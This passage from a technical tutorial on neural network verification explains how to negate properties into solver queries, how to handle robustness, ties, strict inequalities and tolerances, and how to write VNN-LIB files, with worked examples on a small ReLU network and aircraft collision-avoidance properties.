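Two rules of logic turn this into a search. A statement is true for all values exactly when no values make it false, and Bollig defines "for all" in this way in his specification language. A statement of the form "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Together they give:

the property holds exactly when no x and y satisfy P(x), y = N(x) and not Q(y)

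Negation changes only the postcondition, leaving the precondition and the network's constraints as they are. The intermediate variables z and h become unknowns too, so the solver looks for one set of values for all the variables, and the query has no "for all" quantifier.

This is why the query for the property "at most 2.5" has the output condition y > 2.5. A satisfiable query then means that the property is violated, which is easy to misread. Albarghouthi gives a small example with the function f(x) = x, inputs within 0.1 of 1, and the property that the output is at least 1. The constraints 0.9 ≤ x ≤ 1.1, y = x and y < 1 have the solution x = 0.99, which is a counterexample.

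If the output property is not negated, a satisfiable result does not show whether the property holds. For example, the queries y ≤ 2.5 and y ≤ 1.9 are both satisfiable, and the solver may return (0, 0), where the output is 0, for either one. But only the first bound holds for every allowed input.

Negating the postcondition turns each "and" into "or" and each "or" into "and", and reverses every comparison, so that ≤ becomes > and < becomes ≥. For example, the negation of "0.5 ≤ y ≤ 2" is "y < 0.5 or y > 2". The negated condition has as many comparisons as the original.

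### Robustness of a classifier

Suppose a classifier gives each of k classes a score, with yj the score of class j, and the reference input belongs to class c. The classifier is robust on a region if yc > yj for every other class j and every input in the region. Robustness is violated if some input in the region gives yj ≥ yc for at least one other class j. This output condition is a disjunction of k − 1 inequalities, which is nine for a classifier of the ten handwritten digits.

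Albarghouthi's first version of this property runs the network on both x and the reference input and requires the two classes to be equal. Because the reference input is fixed, running the network on it once gives its class, and the query needs only one copy of the network. Properties in which both inputs vary need two copies.

The two ReLUs of N can serve as a small classifier with three classes:

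A = 1.2, B = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2), C = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

At the centre (1/2, 1/2), the scores of A, B and C are 1.2, 0 and 0, so the class is A. Within an L∞ distance r ≤ 1/2 of the centre, B's score is at most 4r and C's is at most 2r. For r = 1/4 these bounds are 1 and 1/2, so the classifier is robust. For r = 1/2 the region is the whole box, which includes (1, 0), where B's score of 2 violates the property.

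The violation is "B ≥ A or C ≥ A". Writing "and" instead of "or" would make the query on the box unsatisfiable, because C never exceeds 1. A verifier would then wrongly report that the classifier is robust on the box.

### One query or k − 1 queries

Some input satisfies "B ≥ A or C ≥ A" exactly when some input satisfies B ≥ A or some input satisfies C ≥ A. The disjunction can therefore be kept in one query or split into a separate query for each other class. The property holds exactly when all the separate queries are unsatisfiable. On the box, the query for B is satisfiable and the query for C is not, so the property fails.

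A single query covering all classes and separate queries for each class always give the same verdict, but the amount of computation differs. If a verifier goes through all activation patterns, it solves at most (k − 1)·2ⁿ linear programs either way. With a single query, if a pattern cannot occur in the region, the verifier can rule it out for all classes at once. Separate queries can run in parallel, and for each class the solver can split on the ReLUs that matter most. The results of separate queries also show which classes inputs in the region can reach.

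In some solvers, such as Reluplex by Katz and colleagues, the core procedure handles only constraints joined by "and", so a surrounding logic solver has to handle any "or". In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) compared their own method with Reluplex on three controllers and could verify significantly more time steps within the same time limit. They attribute this to handling disjunctions directly and reusing information from one step to the next. The comparison does not separate these two effects, and their method covers only two-dimensional input regions.

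*VNN-COMP 2024 Report* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) defines a competition instance as a property, a network and a timeout, so a robustness query with nine alternative classes has one time limit for all of them. If the verifier rules out eight classes and runs out of time on the ninth, the verdict is "unknown". Nine separate queries would at least show that no allowed input produces any of those eight classes.

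Quick bounds often shorten the list before the search begins. In the example, C is at most 1 and A is always 1.2, so the verifier can drop C. Another option is to combine all the alternatives into one extra output of the network.

### Three aircraft properties

Katz and colleagues define ten properties for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. According to MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, the yearly competition uses them as a benchmark, written in VNN-LIB, the standard file format for queries.

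There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
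- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

Angles are measured counterclockwise in radians, from −π to π. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is selected.

| Property | Input conditions | Postcondition | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | it scores more than 1,500 |
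| φ3 | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | it scores at most as much as each of the other four |
| φ8 | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; both speeds from 600 to 1,200 | "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score | some other advisory scores less than both |

For φ1 the violation is a single inequality. For φ3 it is four inequalities joined by "and", so each activation pattern still needs only one linear program. The postcondition of φ8 contains an "or", so it is violated when neither of its two advisories has the lowest score. This happens exactly when one of the other three advisories has a lower score than both, so there are three alternatives with two inequalities each. Katz and colleagues write π as 3.141592, which keeps all the limits rational.

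They tested φ1 on all 45 networks, φ3 on 42 and φ8 on one, for a total of 88 queries. They skipped φ3 on the three networks for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain until the aircraft lose vertical separation, presumably because "clear of conflict" is an acceptable answer there.

A proof covers only the inputs that satisfy the formal precondition, which can be narrower than the property's description in words. Katz and colleagues describe φ8 as a property for large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left". Its input conditions also require the intruder to be behind the aircraft and to the right, in a sector spanning an eighth of a circle, and to fly in nearly the same direction.

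φ3 is about an intruder straight ahead that is flying towards the aircraft. Two aircraft on opposite headings have ψ = π, which is the same angle as −π. The condition ψ ≥ 3.10 allows angles just below π but not those just above −π. An intruder with ψ = −3.12 is also approaching almost head-on, but the property does not cover it. Writing "ψ ≥ 3.10 or ψ ≤ −3.10" would include it. Katz and colleagues use an "or" of this kind for the angle θ in another property, φ6.

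### Ties and strict inequalities

The largest output of N on the box is exactly 2, so the wording of a property decides whether it is true:

| Property | Violation | Answer on the box | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| output at most 2 | y > 2 | unsatisfiable | holds |
| output below 2 | y ≥ 2 | satisfiable, at (1, 0) | violated |

A query format that has only =, ≤ and ≥ cannot distinguish "below 2" from "at most 2", because both violations become y ≥ 2. The answer is then right for "below 2" but wrong for "at most 2". Katz and colleagues allow only these three comparisons in their linear constraints. They note that extensions of the underlying algorithm can handle strict inequalities, but leave them out for simplicity. Bollig's logic also starts from ≤, but it includes "not", so he can define "less than" as "at most and not equal".

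Replacing > with ≥ in a violation can only add solutions. If the query is still unsatisfiable, the property holds, so the mistake never produces a false proof, but it can produce a false counterexample, such as (1, 0) for the property "at most 2". Running the network on the counterexample reveals the error but does not prove the property, since a real violation might exist elsewhere. The slack variable from the procedure over activation patterns determines whether one does.

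Replacing ≥ with > is more dangerous because it removes solutions. For the property "below 2", the condition y > 2 is unsatisfiable, so a verifier would report that the property holds even though it is false.

The aircraft property φ1 has this ambiguity. Katz and colleagues describe the score as below a threshold but define the property as a score of at most 1,500, while Albarghouthi's version is "below 1500". The two versions differ only if the largest score in the region is exactly 1,500. A proof that no input gives y ≥ 1,500 establishes both.

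Ties between classes raise the same problem. At radius 0.3, B reaches 1.2 at (0.8, 0.2), which equals A's score. Whether the classifier is robust depends on the class that such an input gets:

| Rule for ties | Class at (0.8, 0.2) | Violation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first class in the list wins, with A listed first | A | B > A or C > A | holds |
| The first class in the list wins, with A listed last | B | B ≥ A or C ≥ A | violated |
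| A tie has no class | none | B ≥ A or C ≥ A | violated |

When several classes share the top score, Bollig assigns the one with the lowest number. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave the class undefined where two scores are equal, and Albarghouthi assumes that ties do not occur. Counting every tie as a violation is the cautious choice, and it gives conditions with ≥, which can be used directly in a linear program.

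In the aircraft properties of Katz and colleagues, caution can require reading "minimal" differently from one property to another. Property φ3 requires that "clear of conflict" is not minimal, and φ8 requires that "weak left" or "clear of conflict" is minimal. If "minimal" includes ties, a tie for the lowest score between "clear of conflict" and "strong left" violates φ3, which is the cautious reading. But a tie for the lowest score between "weak left" and "strong right" then satisfies φ8, although the system might choose the strong turn. To rule this out, φ8 must count as violated whenever some other advisory's score is less than or equal to the scores of both "weak left" and "clear of conflict".

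### Reachability

Some questions are already about existence, such as whether N can output 1.5 on the box. The output condition is then y = 1.5, without negation, and (0.75, 0) is a solution. There is no solution for y = 2.1.

The constraints have the same form as in a violation query. The query for the property "at most 1.9" and the question "can the output exceed 1.9?" are even identical. Only the interpretation of the answer differs:

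| What the output condition describes | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| a violation | the property is false, and the solution is a counterexample | the property holds |
| a goal | some input reaches the goal, and the solution is an example | no input in the region reaches it |

A satisfiable answer can therefore be the desired result, for example when we check that an aircraft network can give the advisory "strong right" for some input.

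A query returns at most one input, but sometimes one wants a whole set of inputs or outputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur compute two such sets for a region X and a set of outputs Y. The *strongest postcondition* contains every output that inputs in X can produce, and the *weakest precondition* contains every input in X whose output lies in Y. Y is reachable from X exactly when the weakest precondition is not empty, or equivalently when the strongest postcondition overlaps Y.

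For N on the box, the strongest postcondition is the interval from 0 to 2. The weakest precondition for "output at least 1.9" is the small region that a thousand random inputs may miss. It is a polygon with corners at (0.95, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (0.975, 0.025), made up of two triangles, one from each of two activation patterns. The polygon is not convex because it bends inwards at (0.975, 0.025).

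The whole set can reveal errors that nobody thought to specify. Sotoudeh and Thakur drew a map of the advisories that an aircraft network gives for different intruder positions. For some intruders behind the aircraft and to the left, the network advised a weak left turn, towards the intruder.

They also studied whether a controller keeps a pendulum upright over several time steps. Because the state after one step is the input for the next, a single query must include several runs of the network.

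### Preconditions that no input meets

An empty region, such as the one with the mistyped bounds on x1, makes the query unsatisfiable whatever the postcondition is. On that region, a verifier will prove that N is at most 2.5 and also that it is at least 100, because both statements are *vacuously true*.

A mistake in units can also empty a region. In φ7, another of the aircraft properties, the distance goes up to 60,760 feet, or about 18,520 metres. If somebody added this upper limit to φ1 but entered it in metres, the distance would have to be at least 55,947.691 and at most 18,520. No input meets both limits, so all 45 networks, and any other network, would pass.

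Running the query once without the output condition tests for this error. Every input has an output, so the verifier should return "satisfiable" unless the region is empty. If the precondition joins several boxes with "or", each box needs its own test, because an empty box does not affect the verdict.

In a reachability query, an empty region makes every goal unreachable, and the same test detects it.

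An input region can also be much smaller than intended without being empty. To illustrate the older version of VNN-LIB, Roy and colleagues give a query that requires each of ten inputs to be at least 0.0 and at most 0.0. This region contains a single point, so a proof for it would establish no more than running the network once at that point.

### The query as a file

For the new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, Roy and colleagues give this example of a query over real numbers:

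| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(declare-network myNetwork` | introduces a network under a chosen name |
| `(declare-input X real [1,10])` | its input X is a row of ten real numbers |
| `(declare-output Y real [1,2]))` | its output Y is a row of two real numbers |
| `(assert (>= X[0,2] 0.0))` | the third input is at least 0 |
| `(assert (<= X[0,2] 1.0))` | the third input is at most 1 |
| `(assert (<= Y[0,1] 0.5))` | the second output is at most 0.5 |

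Indices start at zero, and the comparison operator comes before its two operands. A complete file also begins with a line giving the format version.

For given networks, the paper defines a query as satisfiable if some input values make all the assertions true at the same time, and unsatisfiable otherwise. The example is therefore satisfiable if some input has a third entry between 0 and 1 and produces a second output of at most 0.5. The input's other nine entries can be any real numbers.

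The format does not mark an assertion as a precondition or a postcondition. An assertion may even combine input and output variables, as in `(assert (> Y[0,0] X[0,0]))`, which describes a violation of "the output never exceeds the first input". The file also does not record whether its author is looking for a violation or a goal. An assertion that the second output is at most 0.5 could be the negation of "the second output is always above 0.5", or it could be a check of whether the network can reach 0.5 or below. A reader needs to know which was intended to interpret the answer "satisfiable".

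VNN-LIB assertions contain no quantifiers, so a user cannot write "for every input" and has to negate the property first. Daggitt et al. (2024) would prefer users to write specifications in a higher-level language, which a compiler would negate and translate to VNN-LIB.

For the property that N is at most 2.5 on the box, the file is:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

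(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0,0] 2.5))
```

VNN-LIB 2.0 has both strict and non-strict comparisons. A file ending with `(> Y[0,0] 2.0)` checks whether the output is always at most 2, and one ending with `(>= Y[0,0] 2.0)` checks whether it is always below 2.

Separate assertions all have to be true, so writing them on separate lines amounts to "and". For the classifier with classes A, B and C, the violation has to be a single assertion:

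```
(assert (or (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0]) (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0])))
```

Splitting it into two lines would require both B and C to reach A's score, and this error made the classifier look robust on the box.

The query file contains no weights. It declares only the shape and number type of the inputs and outputs, and the user passes the network to the solver as a separate file, usually in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. The aircraft networks all have five inputs and five outputs, so one query file for φ1 works for all 45. A verdict therefore applies only to the specific pair of files given to the solver.

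With the type `real`, the solver treats the network as a function on real numbers, even though the deployed network rounds its results.

A solver that answers "satisfiable" returns values for the inputs only. The paper defines the outputs as whatever the network computes from those inputs.

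## Yes-or-no queries and optimization queries

A verification query has a yes-or-no answer, while an optimization query over the same region returns a number, such as the largest output the network can produce. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that steers a car from camera images. If every pixel may be off by up to 5 per cent, a yes-or-no query determines whether the steering error can exceed a chosen angle, and an optimization query finds the largest error.

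### The sign of the smallest margin

The margin of an input is the amount by which its output meets the property, and it is negative if the output breaks the property. For "at most c", the margin at x is c − N(x). To find the smallest margin over a region, a solver can drop the output condition and minimize c − y in the linear program of each activation pattern. The largest output of N on the box is 2, so the smallest margin is c − 2:

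| Property | Smallest margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| at most 2.5 | 0.5 | holds |
| at most 2 | 0 | holds |
| below 2 | 0 | violated |
| at most 1.9 | −0.1 | violated |

The property holds if the minimum is positive and fails if it is negative, in which case the input that reaches the minimum is a counterexample. If the minimum is exactly zero, some input reaches the limit but none goes past it, so the answer depends on whether the property allows the limit itself.

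This reading requires some input to reach the minimum. A ReLU network is continuous, so such an input always exists if the region is bounded and contains its own boundary, like the box. Strict inequalities in the precondition can exclude that input. If the region is the box without its right edge (x1 < 1), the output of N gets arbitrarily close to 2 but never reaches it, so "below 2" is true. A solver that replaces x1 < 1 with x1 ≤ 1 finds a minimum of 0 and wrongly reports a violation.

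A function has no minimum over an empty region. Strong and colleagues' optimizer returns "infeasible" in that case, so a user who specifies an empty region by mistake can find the error without a separate test.

### Turning an output condition into one number

Many output conditions combine several inequalities. Isac and colleagues show how to add a few neurons to a network so that an input meets the condition exactly when a single new output can be at least 0. They build the new output in steps:

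- An inequality c1·y1 + … + ck·yk + b ≥ 0 becomes one neuron with weights c1 to ck, bias b and no activation function.
- "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0" becomes −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b). If a and b are both at least 0, the result is 0. If either is negative, its ReLU is positive and the result is negative.
- "not a ≥ 0", which means a < 0, becomes −a − ε, where ε is an extra input with 0 < ε ≤ 1. Some permitted ε makes this at least 0 exactly when a < 0.

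An equation is two inequalities joined by "and", and a strict inequality is the negation of a non-strict one. The three steps therefore cover every condition that combines linear inequalities without quantifiers.

Take the question of whether the output of N can lie between 1 and 1.5. The inequalities are y − 1 ≥ 0 and 1.5 − y ≥ 0, which give the new output

s = −ReLU(1 − y) − ReLU(y − 1.5)

The property that the output *always* lies between 1 and 1.5 needs the negated condition:

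v = −s − ε = ReLU(1 − y) + ReLU(y − 1.5) − ε

| Input | y | s | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 1 − ε |
| (0.6, 0) | 1.2 | 0 | −ε |
| (1, 0) | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 − ε |

The input (0.6, 0) gives s = 0, so the output can lie in the range. The input (0, 0) with ε = 1 gives v = 0, so the property is false.

The solver has to choose ε itself. If we fixed ε at 0.1, an output of 0.95 would not count as a violation, because v would be 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05. If we allowed ε = 0, the harmless input (0.6, 0) would count as a violation. The extra input plays the same role as the slack variable in the procedure over activation patterns.

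The extra neurons increase the network's size in proportion to the length of the condition, plus at most one ReLU per layer to carry ε to the end. Because ε is positive, it passes through each ReLU unchanged. The output s adds two ReLUs to N, which raises the number of combinations from 4 to 16. But s ≥ 0 forces both new ReLUs to output 0, so a solver can fix them before it starts searching. It can't do the same for v, since a violation can come from either ReLU.

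The construction needs a correction for "or". Isac and colleagues assume that the condition contains only inequalities, "and" and "not", so "a or b" has to be written as "not (not a and not b)". With one negation inside another, the solver can choose an ε that gives the condition the wrong truth value.

The three-class classifier from the robustness example, in which A always scores 1.2, shows the problem. On the upper half of the box, where x2 ≥ 1/2, neither B nor C exceeds 1, so the class is always A. At (1, 1/2), B is 1 and C is 0.5. With ε = 1, the negations of "B ≥ A" and "C ≥ A" give −0.8 and −0.3, and joining them with "and" gives −1.1. The outer negation then gives 1.1 − 1 = 0.1. This is positive, so a verifier would report a violation that does not exist.

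The repair is to move every "not" inwards until it applies to a single inequality, and to encode "a or b" as the larger of a and b. At (1, 1/2) the larger of B − A and C − A is −0.2, which is correct. A single ε then works for the whole condition, because it only has to be small enough for the strict inequalities that are true at the chosen input. The size of the repaired network is still proportional to the size of the condition, so the theorem holds.

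### An output that keeps the margin

The output s is never positive. It is 0 whether the network's output is in the middle of the permitted range or at its edge, so it does not measure by how much the network meets the condition. Bunel and colleagues' construction keeps this information. It encodes the property instead of its violation, turning "and" into the smaller of two margins and "or" into the larger, both of which max-pooling layers can compute. An input is then a counterexample if the new output is at most 0, the opposite of Isac and colleagues' convention.

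For the range from 1 to 1.5, their output is the smaller of y − 1 and 1.5 − y. It is 0.2 at (0.6, 0), −1 at (0, 0) and −0.5 at (1, 0). The minimum over the box is −1, so the property is false, and the worst values of y miss the range by 1. For the classifier, the output is the smaller of A − B and A − C. Within an L∞ distance of 1/4 from the centre, where the highest rival score is 1, the smallest margin is 0.2.

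The 2017 paper handles the boundary inconsistently. It states properties with ≥ but searches for an output of at most 0, so an input exactly at the limit satisfies the property and also counts as a counterexample. The journal version, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019), states properties with >, so the search condition is their exact negation. In its running example, the network outputs −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) for inputs between −2 and 2, and the property is that the output is above −5. The smallest output is −4, so the property holds with a margin of 1.

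When a property mixes strict and non-strict inequalities, a single minimum is not always enough to decide whether it holds. For the property "y is more than 1 and at most 1.5", the smaller of y − 1 and 1.5 − y is 0 both at y = 1, which violates the property, and at y = 1.5, which satisfies it. Isac and colleagues distinguish the two cases by adding an input ε and replacing the strict inequality with y − 1 − ε ≥ 0, which is false at y = 1 for every permitted ε and true at y = 1.5 for any ε up to 0.5.

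### When a search can stop

A yes-or-no query needs only the sign of the smallest margin. A branch-and-bound search keeps an upper bound on this margin, which is the lowest margin found so far at an actual input, and a lower bound, which comes from linear programs with relaxed ReLU constraints. An optimizer continues until the bounds meet or differ by less than a chosen gap, but a decision procedure can stop as soon as the lower bound is above 0 or the upper bound is below 0. Bunel and colleagues get this behaviour from their optimizer by starting the upper bound at 0, so that the search immediately discards any part of the region whose lower bound is above 0.

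For N on the box, the first relaxed linear program gives an upper bound of 2.5 and the input (1, 0), where the actual output is 2, so the largest output lies between 2 and 2.5. These bounds prove that the output is at most c for every c ≥ 2.5 and refute it for every c < 2. A yes-or-no query therefore needs the split on the second ReLU only when 2 ≤ c < 2.5, while an optimization query always needs it to find the exact maximum.

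Queries are thus hardest when the margin is small. Bunel and colleagues used this to build a set of test problems with networks that classify a handwritten digit as odd or even. The query is whether the score for "odd" can exceed the score for "even" by more than a given amount. They varied this amount from −10,000 to 10,000, which changes the margin but not the network.

Optimization can take less work than a yes-or-no query. Some verifiers compute the exact set of possible outputs as a union of polytopes. According to Strong and colleagues, checking that a polytope lies inside a region defined by several inequalities takes one linear program per inequality, while maximizing one linear expression takes one program per polytope. If the region is defined by only one inequality, both queries take one program per polytope.

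A verifier that only answers yes or no can still be used to search for an optimum by bisection, which halves an interval with each query. The simple bounds place the largest output of N, which is 2, between 0 and 3. The first three queries show that the output can exceed 1.5, cannot exceed 2.25, and can exceed 1.875. Fifteen queries narrow the interval to less than 0.0001, but no midpoint ever equals 2, because 2 is two thirds of the way from 0 to 3 and repeated halving only produces fractions whose denominators are powers of two. Strong and colleagues note that bisection always ends if the bounds are floating-point numbers but may not end if they are real numbers.

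Using the counterexamples makes bisection much faster. If the first query returns (1, 0), where the output is 2, the lower bound on the largest output rises to 2 instead of 1.5. A second query for an output above 2 is unsatisfiable, so the maximum is exactly 2.

Strong and colleagues compared bisection, using the verifier Marabou, with a version of Marabou that optimizes within a single search. They also included MIPVerify, which solves the mixed-integer encoding. Each query had a two-hour limit:

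| Task | Queries | Solved by bisection | Solved by Marabou's optimizer | Solved by MIPVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifiers, smallest harmful change | 200 | 29 | 14 | 61 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, smallest harmful change | 225 | 123 | 174 | 138 |
| Taxiway position, largest output | 180 | 120 | 126 | 180 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, largest output | 180 | 82 | 97 | 90 |

A single search solved more queries than bisection on three of the four tasks. The researchers could not explain the exception, the digit classifiers. The networks had at most 800 ReLUs and the solvers date from 2020, so the comparison is more informative about the two approaches than about what solvers can handle now. The researchers also ran three fast local search methods on the largest-output tasks. These often came close to the true maximum but sometimes fell well short.

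The optimum also gives a measure of robustness, which a yes-or-no verdict does not. The upper bounds 2.5 and 2.001 both hold for N on the box, but with margins of 0.5 and 0.001. Margins of different networks are not directly comparable, because multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 without changing any classification.

### The largest safe radius

Distances between inputs do not have this problem. Liu and colleagues list the "maximum allowable disturbance" among the results a verifier can return, and define it as the smallest distance from the reference input to any input that breaks the property. They add that a region violates the property if it extends further than this distance, which is true for a ball around the reference input but not in general. If the reference input is the centre (1/2, 1/2) of the box and the property is "output at most 1.2",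 the distance is 0.3 in the L∞ norm. The line segment from the centre to (0, 1/2) extends to a distance of 0.5, yet N is 0 everywhere on it.

A series of yes-or-no queries can find this distance, because a ball contains every smaller ball with the same centre. If the property holds at one radius, it holds at all smaller ones, and if it fails at one radius, it fails at all larger ones. Bisection can therefore discard half of the remaining radii after each verdict. In the example, the property holds at radius 0 and fails at radius 0.5:

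| Radius | Largest output | Verdict | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | holds | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 1.5 | violated | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 1.25 | violated | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | 1.125 | holds | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |
| 0.296875 | 1.1875 | holds | 0.296875 to 0.3125 |

The largest output within radius r is 4r, so the interval converges to 0.3. Its length falls below 0.001 after nine queries. A counterexample can again shorten the search. For example, at radius 0.375 the solver might return (0.85, 0.2), where the output is 1.35. This input is only 0.35 from the centre, so the upper end of the interval can drop to 0.35.

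*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines the robustness radius as the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of the radii at which a violation exists. The infimum itself may or may not be a safe radius. For "at most 1.2" the infimum is 0.3, and the ball of radius 0.3 contains no violation, so 0.3 is the largest safe radius. For "below 1.2" the infimum is also 0.3, but the point (0.8, 0.2) lies at exactly that distance and violates the property with an output of 1.2. Every radius under 0.3 is safe, so there is no largest safe radius. Bisection produces the same kind of interval in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them unless it happens to test 0.3 itself.

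If only finitely many radii matter, bisection gives an exact answer. *QVIP* (2022), which verifies networks that compute with fixed-point numbers, notes that bisection finds the exact maximum radius only if the radii are also fixed-point values. For images with integer pixel values from 0 to 255, there are 256 possible L∞ radii, so eight queries are enough to find the largest safe one.

For real-valued radii, a solver can instead minimize the distance directly. When both ReLUs are on, the output is 3u − v, where u and v are the changes from the centre. If u and v must lie between −t and t, the smallest t that allows 3u − v ≥ 1.2 is 0.3, reached at (0.8, 0.2). No other pattern allows a smaller t, so solving four linear programs, one per pattern, gives the exact minimum distance.

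Every series of radius queries reaches the hard cases because it approaches the radius where the margin is zero. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a search in steps of 0.02, then in steps of 0.002 near the radius where the verdict changes. Even with an hour per query, the solvers often timed out in that range.

Elsaleh and colleagues reduce the computation by reusing results. If no input in a ball can break the property under a certain combination of ReLU states, no input in a smaller ball inside it can either. In the example, the combination with only the second ReLU on gives an output of at most 0.75 within radius 0.375, so a verifier that has recorded this can skip that combination at radius 0.3125. Results don't carry over from smaller balls to larger ones, because a combination that is impossible in a small ball may occur in a larger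 one.

In tests on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with intervals at most 0.001 wide, reuse cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185. Most images therefore still had no radius to that precision.

When a verifier can time out or answer "unknown", the largest radius it proves safe is only a lower bound on the largest safe radius. The true value may be much larger, since a failed proof at some radius does not mean that a violation exists there. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) returns such a lower bound after a fixed number of bisection steps.

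### What an error tolerance does to the verdict

Optimizers usually stop when a small gap remains between their bounds, so the number they return can have the wrong sign. For example, the property "the output of N is at most 1.99995" is false, with a smallest margin of −0.00005. An optimizer with a gap of 0.0001 may stop at an input where the output is 1.99991 and the margin is 0.00004. The algorithm from Bunel and colleagues returns this margin as an upper bound on the smallest margin, and its positive sign suggests that the property holds.

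Checking both bounds prevents the error. The lower bound is still at most −0.00005, so zero lies between the bounds and the correct verdict is "unknown". The verifier can confirm the property only if the lower bound is positive, and refute it only if an actual input has a negative margin. With a fixed gap between the bounds, an otherwise complete verifier cannot settle properties whose smallest margin is too close to zero.

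Bisection also finds distances only to within a tolerance. In Strong and colleagues' tests, it reported that no harmful input existed if it had found none up to 0.0001 from the edge of the region, so it would miss any harmful input in that last strip.

Isac and colleagues add a tolerance to the query by asking whether the new output can be at least −τ, for some small positive τ, instead of at least 0. This condition is weaker, so "unsatisfiable" remains correct, but "satisfiable" may be wrong. For example, N cannot output 2.05 or more on the box, but the largest value of y − 2.05 is −0.05, so with τ = 0.1 the answer is "satisfiable". In a violation query, the tolerance can cause false alarms but not false proofs.

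The effect of τ depends on how one writes the condition. Multiplying the inequality by 10 gives 10y − 20.5 ≥ 0, which has the same solutions, but its left side is at most −0.5, so with τ = 0.1 the answer is now "unsatisfiable". The tolerance also removes the difference between strict and non-strict inequalities. The violation of "at most 2" becomes y − 2 − ε ≥ −τ, which the input (1, 0) satisfies for any ε up to τ. A tolerant query therefore cannot prove "at most 2" for N, however small τ is.

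Isac and colleagues also note that a tolerance on the final output differs from a tolerance on every neuron. They consider the per-neuron tolerance more intuitive and leave the relation between the two for future work.

Numerical solvers have tolerances, even for yes-or-no queries. In the mixed-integer encoding, the constraint h ≤ U·d keeps the output h of an inactive ReLU at 0 by setting d = 0. If the solver accepts d = 0.00001 as 0 and U is 10,000, then h can be as large as 0.1. Bunel and colleagues saw the effect of such tolerances on 500 collision-detection problems. The versions of their mixed-integer method that searched for any solution with an output of at most 0 stopped at solutions where the output was exactly 0, and some of these were not real counterexamples. The version that minimized the output and stopped only at a negative value gave the correct verdict on all 500.

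## Properties that compare several runs or several networks

Local robustness needs only one run per query because the reference input is fixed and its class is known before the search starts. Other requirements relate two runs, and neither input is fixed. For example, a loan model should reach the same decision when only the applicant's gender changes, and a compressed network should agree with the original on every input. Computer scientists call a requirement that relates several runs a *hyperproperty*. In the table, x and x' range over all inputs in a region:

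| Property | Formula, for all x and x' | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded change | if x and x' differ by at most δ in every coordinate, N(x) and N(x') differ by at most ε | the inputs are that close, but the outputs differ by more than ε |
| Global robustness | if x and x' differ by at most δ in every coordinate, they get the same class | the inputs are that close, but the classes differ |
| Monotonicity in input 1 | if x1 ≤ x1' and the other inputs are equal, N(x) ≤ N(x') | N(x) > N(x') |
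| Fairness | if x and x' differ only in the sensitive input, they get the same class | the classes differ |
| Equivalence of N and M | if x = x', N's class for x is M's class for x' | the classes differ |

### Two copies of the constraints

A violation of any of these properties consists of two inputs, so the query needs two sets of variables. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, duplicate every variable and constraint of the network to form what they call a product network. An ordinary verifier can then search for a violation.

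Take the claim that inputs of N at most δ apart in every coordinate give outputs at most 4δ apart. The query contains the five constraints for N, the same five with primes, the box constraints for both inputs, and:

−δ ≤ x1 − x1' ≤ δ, −δ ≤ x2 − x2' ≤ δ

y − y' > 4δ

The opposite violation, y' − y > 4δ, needs no query of its own, because swapping the two copies turns one into the other.

Two copies have four ReLUs and therefore 16 joint activation patterns. All 16 occur for every positive δ, since the four triangles of the box meet at its centre and two nearby inputs can lie in any two of them. None of the 16 linear programs has a solution, because N(x) − N(x') is at most 4δ. N equals the largest of its four linear formulas at every input, so if f is the formula that gives N(x), then N(x') is at least f(x'), and N(x) − N(x') is at most f(x) − f(x'). The absolute values of each formula's coefficients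 add up to at most 4, so f(x) − f(x') is at most 4δ. This bound is tight because the inputs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3) are 0.1 apart in each coordinate, and their outputs, 0.4 and 0.8, differ by 0.4.

The constraints that link the inputs are essential, because bounding each copy separately shows only that both outputs lie between 0 and 2, which allows a difference of 2 however small δ is.

A variable t can replace the fixed distance δ. With t at least as large as each difference between the inputs, the violation y − y' > 4t covers all distances in one query. If the query is unsatisfiable, N is Lipschitz continuous with constant 4, meaning that its output changes by at most 4 per unit of distance.

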